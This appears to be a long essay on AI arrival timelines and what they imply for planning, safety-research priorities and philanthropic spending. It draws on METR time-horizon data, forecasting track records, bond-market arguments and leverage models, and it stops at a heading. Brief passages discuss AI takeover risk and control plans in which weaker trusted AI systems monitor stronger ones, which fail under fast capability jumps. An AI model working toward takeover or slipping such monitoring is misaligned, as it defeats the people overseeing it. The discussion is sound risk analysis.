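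Google has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up its AI development. In October, according to the technology site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI was already speeding up training and releases. Both remarks come from *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist. They can be consistent with DeepMind's report, because AI can save engineers a great deal of time without making models improve faster if progress is limited by the time experiments take or the supply of chips. For the same reason, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would be much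 more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

### METR's trend and its limits

METR also measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

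The projected date depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose AI could run long research projects alone once its time horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months each, they would take until autumn 2028. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the rate from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year. At that rate, about seven months per doubling, AI would reach the threshold in mid-2030. Nobody knows whether a working year is the right threshold, or whether any threshold on these tasks would be right.

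The doubt is about work without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new evaluations for AI. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to train one that way to choose a research direction, because the choice may take a year to prove good or bad.

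Naam supports this point with figures from inside the companies. AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times as long. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. But Naam calculates that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it bears directly on whether real work keeps pace with benchmarks, which the METR trend alone cannot show.

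### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament for experts on particular risks and for superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on earlier questions. By 2025 it could score the short-range questions, four of which were about AI. Three were about benchmark results, and the fourth was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the averages were 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts.

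Both groups, especially the superforecasters, therefore expected much slower progress than occurred. The four questions are not independent tests, though, since one surprise about language models could make the forecasts on all of them wrong. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about long-run extinction, so it could not use the scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe.

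Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, up from about five for the previous record-holder, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original median, although the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

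The people who follow the subject most closely have still revised their dates repeatedly. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do nearly all remote jobs was once 2027, but it had moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

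Forecasters should revise when they learn something, but if someone's probability of arrival before 2030 rises at nearly every revision, the earlier forecasts were leaving out something predictable. Crowd forecasts have shown this pattern. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast for the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the forecast dates moved about 30 percent nearer between 2022 and 2023. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) similarly argues that people should have made November's revisions months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. Mowshowitz still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that others have now revised too far.

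On this record, forecasters have tended to underrate AI's progress on tests, which is a reason to distrust very late dates but weaker evidence for any particular early date. No forecast of transformative AI has yet come true, and AI can do well on a benchmark years before the economy changes. Ord favors a wide distribution because informed people with different expertise disagree so much that anyone confident in a narrow range must think most of the others are mistaken. That seems right for someone without strong evidence of their own. People inside an AI company may have such evidence, but the public can't examine it.

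### What a distribution does to a five-year plan

Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years that a book needs to have much influence. If the book is worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80 percent of its expected value. In general a project worth V that needs T years to pay off has an expected value of

V × (1 − F(T)),

where F(T) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within T years. Losing a fifth of the value over five years is the same as discounting at about 4.6 percent a year, even with no pure time preference. Someone with Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026 would have given roughly an even chance of arrival in five years. That is equivalent to a rate of about 15 percent, so a disagreement about timelines can matter more to a five-year decision than the whole argument between Stern and Nordhaus.

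Suppose an author could instead write a policy brief worth 10 units, which pays off in a year, or the book, worth 15. On Ord's timelines, the book's value falls to 12 units, and it is still the better choice. On Kokotajlo's, the book's value falls to about 7.5 units and the brief's to 9, since Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive within a year. The book would then need to start at more than 18 units to be the better choice. Ord guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off remains the best about half the time after this correction, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

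The loss is greater for work that brings benefits over many years. A training programme might need five years to set up and then yield one unit of benefit a year for ten years, but only until transformative AI arrives. If the yearly chance of arrival stays at the level that gives Ord's 1 in 5, the expected total is 6.3 units instead of 10. That is a 37 percent loss, nearly twice the book's.

A planner who replaces the distribution with its median gets all of these cases wrong. The book loses everything if the date is fixed at 2030 but nothing if it is fixed at 2038. Ord illustrates the problem with American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later still. An official who plans only for the next term, because it is the most likely, has planned for an outcome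 with about a one-in-three chance. Ord adds that naming a year also hurts the forecaster's reputation, because most people will treat 2027 as a failed prediction if the year passes quietly, even if the forecaster had said that arrival by then was unlikely.

Mowshowitz concludes from the same uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later one. A single project can rarely meet both requirements, but a funder with many projects can back some that suit an early arrival and others that suit a later one.

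### The argument from interest rates

Repayment of a bond is worthless if transformative AI kills everyone before the bond is due, and worth very little if AI makes everyone extremely rich by then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who expected either outcome soon would save less and borrow more, which would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that transformative AI was probably a long way off or that the market was badly wrong.

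They use the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, to predict what markets will do. A yearly chance of extinction adds to δ and faster growth raises g, so either would raise the real interest rate, r. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1, if everyone knew the economy would grow at 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the real rate would be 31 percent instead of 3. No real rate in their data exceeded 5 percent.

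Nobody has that kind of certainty, so it helps to ask how much a mere chance of AI should add. Assume that repayment is worth nothing at all to the lender if transformative AI arrives before the bond is due. That is the largest effect AI could have through this channel. The lender then needs roughly these extra percentage points of interest a year:

| Chance of arrival before repayment | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
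|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50 percent | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 80 percent | 17.5 | 5.5 |

Even Ord's broad timelines would noticeably raise interest rates in such a market, since they put the chance of arrival within ten years between those in the first two rows. But the assumption is extreme. AI that doubled the rate of technological progress would meet Ord's definition, yet it might raise economic growth only from 2 to 4 percent. With η at 1, that would add two points to interest rates, and only for the years after arrival. Low rates are therefore much better evidence about extinction or explosive growth than about transformative AI in Ord's sense.

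Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Where real rates were higher, growth over the following 10 to 20 years also tended to be higher. On the line they fitted to the ten-year data, the American real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, and the British rate of −0.2 percent to growth of 0.7 percent. They warn against taking these numbers seriously because the periods overlap, the four economies move together, and the data contain nothing like 30 percent growth.

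The paper has no direct evidence on extinction and relies on studies of individuals. After a new AIDS therapy in Malawi lengthened people's expected lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't establish whether the investors who set bond prices think about AI in this way.

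One objection is that real interest rates are too poorly understood to support the argument. The economist Tyler Cowen's "third law" is that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow and colleagues quote it and attribute the problem to the difficulty of measuring expected inflation, which they avoid by using inflation-linked bonds. This solves the measurement problem but limits the data to two or three decades.

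Fear can also push rates down. People who expect a disaster they will survive may save more, and those who expect to lose their jobs to AI have an obvious reason to do so. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices depend mostly on the rich, who would gain from AI. A 2025 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds higher rates even when households compete to save. In Maresca's model, AI takes over human work, and a household's share of the resulting income depends on how much wealth it holds when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which lowers what capital earns in production. But interest rates rise, because lenders want compensation for giving up some of their claim on AI income along with their capital. If shares are proportional to wealth, one-year rates reach 10 to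 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. So this motive for saving makes the low rates harder to reconcile with short timelines.

The more serious weakness is that the market has no easy way to correct itself. A trader who expects superintelligence in 2029 can bet that rates will rise, but the profit is useful only if other investors come to agree early enough for the trader to enjoy it. If they agree only at the last moment, the trader will have little use for the money, being either dead or already rich. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, at least, could act on a belief that the market is wrong by borrowing cheaply and spending the money on AI safety at once.

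Rates have since risen. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent in the autumn of 2021, and Freeman and Groom's 2026 review puts the yield on long-dated British linkers at about 2 percent. AI is probably not the main reason. The American 30-year rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6 percent at the end of that year, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. ChatGPT had been out for only a month by then. Freeman and Groom's Ramsey calculation, which assumes ordinary growth and makes no allowance for AI, gives nearly the same figure as today's British yield, leaving almost nothing for AI to explain.

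In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi run a more direct test by measuring how bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Chow and colleagues would predict a rise if each release had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. With so few releases, other news in the same weeks could account for some of the movement.

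## Whether effort achieves more if AI arrives early or late

Someone choosing what to work on should weight each possible arrival date by its probability times its leverage, meaning the good their effort would do if transformative AI arrived then. A date with a 10 percent chance deserves as much weight as one with a 40 percent chance if the same work would do four times as much good at the less likely date. Oscar Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people have given the probabilities far more thought than the leverage.

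### Reasons on each side

If AI research became fully automated in 2027, few people would have worked on the dangers by then, so each additional person would make more difference. They would also know better what to do, because the developers would probably be today's leading companies, using methods similar to today's. Forethought points out that many people in AI safety already work at or with those companies, which makes the companies more likely to adopt a new safety technique or listen to an unusual concern, such as whether AI systems are sentient. By 2045 a government, quite possibly China's, might run the leading project, and outsiders would have much less influence.

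The danger of AI takeover is probably also greater if AI arrives early. Many plans for preventing a takeover rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, which works badly if capabilities jump too quickly. Early arrival makes such jumps more likely because AI can improve its own software much faster than anyone can build chip factories, and the fast kinds of self-improvement will probably come first. One good argument the other way is that today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a deep grasp of human values, and whatever replaces them may lack this.

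If AI arrives late, money and expertise have more time to grow, and people have more time to learn how to use them. Researchers have studied some dangers in depth only in the last few years, including coups carried out with AI, so another decade might produce much better ideas. Change would probably also be slower once it began, giving institutions more warning and a period when they could use large numbers of AI systems that were as able as human researchers but still under control. But everyone else would have had longer to prepare as well. Governments and other funders would be doing more, leaving less risk for any one person to remove.

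Effort does not always achieve more where the danger is greater. Delaney describes an optimist who thinks disaster is likely only if AI comes unusually soon, and who therefore concentrates on early dates. A pessimist might instead consider the early dates hopeless and work on late ones. Both can be reasoning correctly. Suppose that some effort multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1, whatever they were before. It adds 2.4 percentage points if the chance of survival was 50 percent, but only 0.8 if it was 90 percent and 0.9 if it was 10 percent. An optimist who puts survival at 50 percent with early arrival and 90 percent with late arrival gets nearly three times as much from the effort in the early case. A pessimist whose figures are 10 and 50 percent gets about 2.7 times as much in the late case.

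### What the future would be worth

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, think the usual argument leaves out how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is better, and how good it is also depends on when AI arrives.

Let P be the chance of avoiding AI takeover. Let V be the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale where 0 is a future under AI control and 1 is the best achievable. Before anyone acts, the future has an expected value of P × V. An effort that raises P by ΔP and V by ΔV adds

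ΔP × V + (P + ΔP) × ΔV.

MacAskill and Taylor call the part before the plus sign takeover impact and the part after it trajectory impact. Research on controlling AI systems mostly has takeover impact, while work to prevent a human coup has trajectory impact. For simplicity, they treat each project as having only one kind of impact.

To estimate V, they assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. Getting there requires four successes over roughly the next century:

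- fewer than 20 people never come to control almost all of the world's resources
- no other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, wrecks civilisation
- enough of the people with influence start from values that would lead them somewhere good if they thought carefully
- they do think carefully, and manage to strike bargains with people who want something else

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well, so V is the product of all four. MacAskill and Taylor made separate estimates.

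| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
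| V as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's rows for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, so the printed 0.14 is probably an error. With the corrected figure, the future is worth about 1.75 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2045, rather than the stated 1.93 times. The correction doesn't change the ranking, and both Taylor and MacAskill put 2035 first. The 2035 future is worth about 30 percent more than the 2027 one on Taylor's numbers and about 50 percent more on MacAskill's. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027.

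The middle date does well in Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power because an early arrival is dangerous mainly in that a few Americans might seize power in the rush, and a late one mainly in that China might win. Taylor gives China a 10 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage if AI arrives in 2027 and 50 percent if it arrives in 2045, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time, which adds 5 points of risk in 2027 and 25 in 2045. Between the same dates, America's chance of such an advantage falls from 85 to 35 percent, and the risk of a coup if America dominates falls from 22 to 7 percent, so the American contribution to the risk drops from about 19 points to 2.

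An obvious objection is that the note barely explains why the United States would lose its lead. MacAskill's estimate of the American chance of winning the race falls from 95 percent in 2027 to 50 percent in 2045. The note's reasons are that China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and that a late intelligence explosion would depend more on building factories quickly, which China may do better. Toby Ord adds, in *Broad Timelines*, that American export controls have given China a motive to build its own chip industry, and that by 2035 it will have had 13 years to do so. These are reasons to expect a smaller lead, but they hardly justify even odds. The objection probably weakens MacAskill's estimate more than Taylor's. MacAskill's largest drop between 2035 and 2045 is in the row on good-enough values, partly because a Chinese victory would leave fewer people with power. Taylor's largest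 drop is in the last row, where another worry is that AI-made ideologies will corrupt people's values.

The assumption that a merely decent future has almost no value matters even more. If every future that misses one of the four steps were instead worth half as much as the best one, Taylor's V would be about 0.61 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2035, and the gap would shrink from 30 percent to 5 percent. MacAskill's gap would shrink to about 2 percent. This alternative overstates the value of the few futures that end in extinction. Still, the claim that takeover is more worth preventing in 2035 depends largely on a value judgement about how much better the best future is than an ordinary good one.

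MacAskill and Taylor don't rely heavily on their numbers, several of which Taylor calls "illegible guesses". They had expected a late arrival to look best because an early one seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds, partly because of China. They think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They mainly want others to remember to multiply by V.

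### Who should aim at which date

For preventing AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor advise researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once to focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. Skilled people will probably be scarcer than money in those scenarios, and MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that they could achieve the extra 30 to 50 percent of risk reduction needed. They advise funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, whereas a slower transition might let a funder hire thousands of AI researchers. When a funder should release the money is a separate question.

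MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people who want to make the future better if humanity avoids an AI takeover should focus on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045. Their work counts only if humanity avoids takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely if AI arrives late. They could not decide whether the work would be easier by then, since better understanding might not make up for having less influence over whoever is building the AI.

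This advice is now slightly out of date for the earliest arrival dates. MacAskill and Taylor think efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, but by December 2026 the end of 2027 was only about 13 months away, which is below that range. A researcher already working on a useful project may still finish in time, but someone who has to change fields first probably won't.

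The best date to plan for also depends on a person's circumstances. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that an official who has spent ten years reaching an influential post might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student who may not have graduated by 2029 can therefore reasonably gamble on a later date, while someone whose influence has stopped growing should concentrate on early dates. Todd puts the best date where the rising curve of a person's ability to help crosses the falling curve of how neglected the problem is, but the crossing point depends on the units used for each curve. Allowing for how likely each date is, the best date is the one after which ability grows more slowly, in percentage terms, than the value of each unit of help falls.

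Delaney tentatively recommends that the field as a whole aim at the 30th percentile of its timelines, which on Ord's distribution would be in the early 2030s. One reason is that people can switch from early to late plans if AI is slow to arrive, but cannot easily switch from late to early plans if it arrives soon. The exception is work such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

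### How large the difference might be

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, quantifies the advantage of early dates. It starts with when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some milestone, because many of those decisions will come after the milestone. The author takes the share for each date from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, multiplies it by leverage, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

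| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and would then be 40 percent more effective from 2029 through 2036. If only the share of decisions matters, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, slightly better than the 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for starting work at once. If early work counts triple, the degree still scores 63, but starting at once scores 90.

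The author adapted the multipliers from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a somewhat different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". Such an error hardly matters for this decision, because any early multiplier above 1.2 would make the degree the worse choice, but it matters a great deal for someone whose training would triple their effectiveness.

The multiplier of 3 is based on early work being more neglected and easier to target. Neither reason depends on how good the future would be, so it makes sense to combine the multiplier with MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of V. Dividing 3 by 1.3 or 1.5 leaves early work with roughly twice the leverage of work aimed at the mid-2030s. Their correction reduces the early advantage but would reverse it only if the true multiplier were much lower than 3.

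An older analysis makes the structure of the problem clearer. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, even to within a factor of ten. In that situation, going from 10 researchers to 20 should improve the chance of success about as much as going from 100 to 200. One more researcher then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is

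(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early),

where p is the probability of the scenario, n measures how well people can already tell what will be useful in it, and r is the total work it will receive. The median guesses of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They multiply to 3.3, so direct work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable even though that scenario seemed less than a quarter as likely.

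That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which effort on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. A 1 percent boost now is then still a 1 percent boost whenever the solution is needed, so work on the late scenario is no longer less valuable because more will eventually be done on it. Besides probability, only the amount of past work on each scenario matters. The median guess was that the late scenario had received three times as much, which makes early-scenario work 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as late-scenario work, so late-scenario work is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival.

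The guesses varied so much that, in the model of direct work, the lowest answers to all three questions combine to 0.12 and the highest to 153. Some are also out of date. On Ord's distribution, AI is now about as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the following fifty years. Raising only the probability ratio, from 0.22 to 1, would give 15 in the model of direct work and 3 in the growth model, so both would favour the early scenario. But much safety research now studies current models, and if more past work has gone into the early scenario than the late one, the growth model favours the late one even at equal odds.

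### Leaving questions to later researchers

The 1/x rule also suggests leaving some questions for later. Some AI strategy researchers argue that AI will eventually make it possible to do a hundred times as much strategic research as people do now, perhaps in about five years. Work done today on problems that arise after that point would add little to what comes later. On this view, researchers should concentrate on what people need to understand before then, such as which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of the work of government. They can postpone questions like how to divide up distant galaxies or write laws for superintelligent agents. Advocates would still do a little work on the postponed questions in case they are wrong about the timing, and would make an exception for work that helps later researchers get started.

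Ord accepts the logic if the later research is certain to happen, but doubts that it is. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hundred times as much work gets done on a question in time, and otherwise almost none. Work on it now keeps about half its value, because it is nearly useless if the later work happens and fully useful if it doesn't. A project that was well ahead of the alternatives can lose half its value and still be the best choice. At a 90 percent chance, current work keeps only about a tenth of its value, which is a much stronger reason to work on something else.

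The same reasoning applies to how a whole field divides its work. If the value of one more unit of work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done on it, a question with a 50 percent chance of becoming redundant deserves half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance. A question with a 90 percent chance still deserves a tenth as much, which is much more than a token amount.

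The remaining disagreement is about how often anyone can be more than 90 percent sure that AI help will arrive in time. Those who favour postponing expect enormous progress on nearly everything, and think help is almost bound to arrive in time for some questions. They also argue that researchers should directly consider the worlds without such help, since one person may have much more or much less influence in them. Ord replies that AI may become good at engineering well before philosophy, that outsiders may lack access to the best systems, and that people may need an answer early because persuading others of it takes years. In the METR exercise, staff judged none of the models' proposed evaluations useful, which gives some support to Ord's worry about uneven abilities, at least for now.

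A project may be worth starting even if the person who starts it cannot finish it. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that later AI systems could continue unfinished alignment research, meaning research on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. The researcher would then contribute a direction that the AI might otherwise have neglected. This argument applies more to slow theoretical work than to slow practical work, since an AI can continue an unfinished proof more easily than it can take over a person's political career.

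### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. Betting means acting as though AI will certainly come early. The Coefficient Giving figures illustrate the difference. A field that put 44 percent of its effort into the years before 2029, which hold only 15 percent of the important decisions, would be hedging heavily, while one that put in 95 percent would be betting.

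Under the 1/x rule, the best split of a field's total effort is proportional to the weighted shares, because under any other split, the next unit of work would do more good in some periods than in others. Individuals can still specialise completely in one period. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord grants that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and objects only to everyone making the same bet. *Timelines to what?* suggests that the safety field is probably already fairly close to the right split. If so, it makes little difference which period the next person chooses.

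Ord told Wiblin that governments give far too little attention to the chance that AI comes very soon. He worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will pick whichever date is most convenient. He compares their situation to that of a town beside a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. It should also start building the earthworks, in case it does have ten years.

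Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are already hedging strongly against early arrival and may have slipped into betting on it. Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay for Forethought, thinks most of them should focus on early arrival anyway, partly because work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Another commenter doesn't think the field hedges well, because many people study problems other than alignment as if there were plenty of time, and hardly any of them explain how those problems would get solved if there isn't. Greenblatt's point about which work stays useful seems right for research on monitoring AI systems, but it is weaker for plans built around today's companies and politicians. Ord observes that there were no large language models in early 2017, and that another nine years could bring different leading companies,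 a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or mass unemployment. He advises people not to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now, and not to make predictions that will discredit them if AI arrives late.

Ord defends slow projects such as founding a field or an organisation, doing foundational research, earning a doctorate, and rising through a large institution. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and by 2026 it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to establish AI governance as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples are successes picked in hindsight, and they had a decade or more to grow. Ord concedes that a new project may not get that long, and that it can lose more of its impact because AI safety is becoming less neglected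 than because it might finish too late.

Some results may be impossible to get faster. Ord gave Wiblin the example of Cold War arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone thought of sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could photograph them. Ord says that many people who now call an AI agreement with China probably impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

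## Whether philanthropists should spend now or invest and spend later

Funders can usually give more by waiting, because invested money tends to grow, whereas researchers can't save a year's work for later. How much AI funders should hold back became a subject of active debate in 2026. Advice on how much of its budget a large donor should give away before the end of 2029 ranges from 5 to 50 percent.

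### The break-even test

Compare giving a dollar now with investing it and giving the proceeds later. Waiting does more good if

G × s × e > 1,

where G is the factor by which the investment grows, s is the chance that the money survives and still goes to its original purpose, and e is the good a dollar does later, relative to a dollar now. With tenfold growth and a 60 percent chance of survival, G × s is 6, so later money need only be a sixth as effective. A survival chance of 60 percent is roughly what remains after five years if each year brings a 10 percent chance that the fund collapses or the donor loses interest. With ordinary growth of 5 percent a year over the same five years, later money would have to be about 1.3 times as effective as money now. The case for waiting therefore needs either extraordinary returns or much better opportunities later.

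People can easily misuse the test by averaging each factor before multiplying. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to grow 19-fold or stay flat. If they boom, other donors become rich too, and a dollar does only a twentieth as much good as today. If they stay flat, it does as much as today. A saved dollar therefore does 19/20 as much good as a dollar spent today if shares boom, and exactly as much if they stay flat. The average is 0.975, even with no risk of losing the money. Multiplying average growth by average effectiveness instead gives 10 × 0.525 = 5.25, which wrongly suggests an overwhelming case for waiting.

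The test also applies only to the next dollar. As a funder gives more now, the remaining opportunities get worse, so it is usually best to spend some money now and invest the rest. If the 1/x rule holds for the money spent in each period, a funder who controls all of a cause's money should divide it according to how much each period matters, regardless of investment returns. Doubling the return doubles the number of later dollars but halves what each achieves. High returns favour waiting only if extra dollars lose their value more slowly than the 1/x rule implies, or if other donors to the same cause don't earn the same returns.

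### Patient and impatient funders

The idea of *patient philanthropy*, which means investing for decades or longer before giving, comes mainly from the economist Philip Trammell. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) considers two funders who support the same cause and earn the same return on their investments, but have different rates of pure time preference. The good they do each year depends on their combined spending that year, with diminishing returns.

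The impatient funder spends heavily in the early years. The patient funder sees that an extra dollar would add little then and that later years will be short of money, so it saves for those years. The impatient funder can foresee these savings, so it spends even faster. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. Even a slight difference in patience produces this split.

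The patient funder's wait can be very long. Suppose the impatient funder has a pure time preference of 4 percent a year and holds 90 percent of the money, while the patient funder has a rate of 0.5 percent and holds the rest. If the value of spending is logarithmic (the 1/x rule), a funder supporting the cause alone would spend a share of its capital each year equal to its rate of time preference. When both support the cause, the patient funder in Trammell's model gives nothing for about 86 years, while a 5 percent annual return makes its fund about 70 times as large. Total spending on the cause then falls by more than half, because the impatient funder has used up its money in the early years.

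A law that forced the patient funder to pay out a minimum each year would greatly reduce the good its money does, because the money would go into years that already have plenty of funding. Trammell shows that as a patient funder's share of total funding shrinks towards zero, it would give up nearly its whole budget to avoid such a rule. American senators proposed one in 2021 for *donor-advised funds*, accounts that let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later.

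The assumption that donors differ in patience is realistic. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44 percent of 377 respondents reported no pure time preference, and 10 percent reported a rate of 5 percent a year or more.

Critics doubt that money spent later would do much good. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, calculates that $10 billion saves at least 1.8 million lives today, at $5,500 each. Invested at 7 percent for a century, it would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save about 1.2 million. In the break-even test, G is 868 and e is 1/1,364, which gives 0.64 even if the fund is certain to survive. Waiting would save more lives if saving each one then cost less than about $4.8 million, so the result depends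 on a forecast of African growth over a hundred years that nobody can make with confidence.

Bouchard also argues that poor people would rather have the money now and could invest it themselves. Trammell replied under the post that this is where they disagree. People discount their own later years and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so a funder who gives everyone equal weight should be more patient than the recipients. Trammell added that, until patient funders control a large share of the money, giving at some later date would probably do more good, but that the argument does not favour a delay of 100 years in particular.

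If money is useless after transformative AI arrives, the yearly chance of arrival adds to both funders' discount rates and shortens the patient funder's wait. At the rate that gives Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years, the patient funder in the example would wait about 28 years instead of 86. There would then be a 72 percent chance that AI arrives before the money is spent. Waiting is still the best policy in the model because the impatient funder covers the early years well. This reasoning suits a cause like malaria nets, where each year's spending does its good roughly within that year. AI safety research is different because nearly all of its benefit depends on how much research has accumulated when AI arrives.

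### A model built for AI safety

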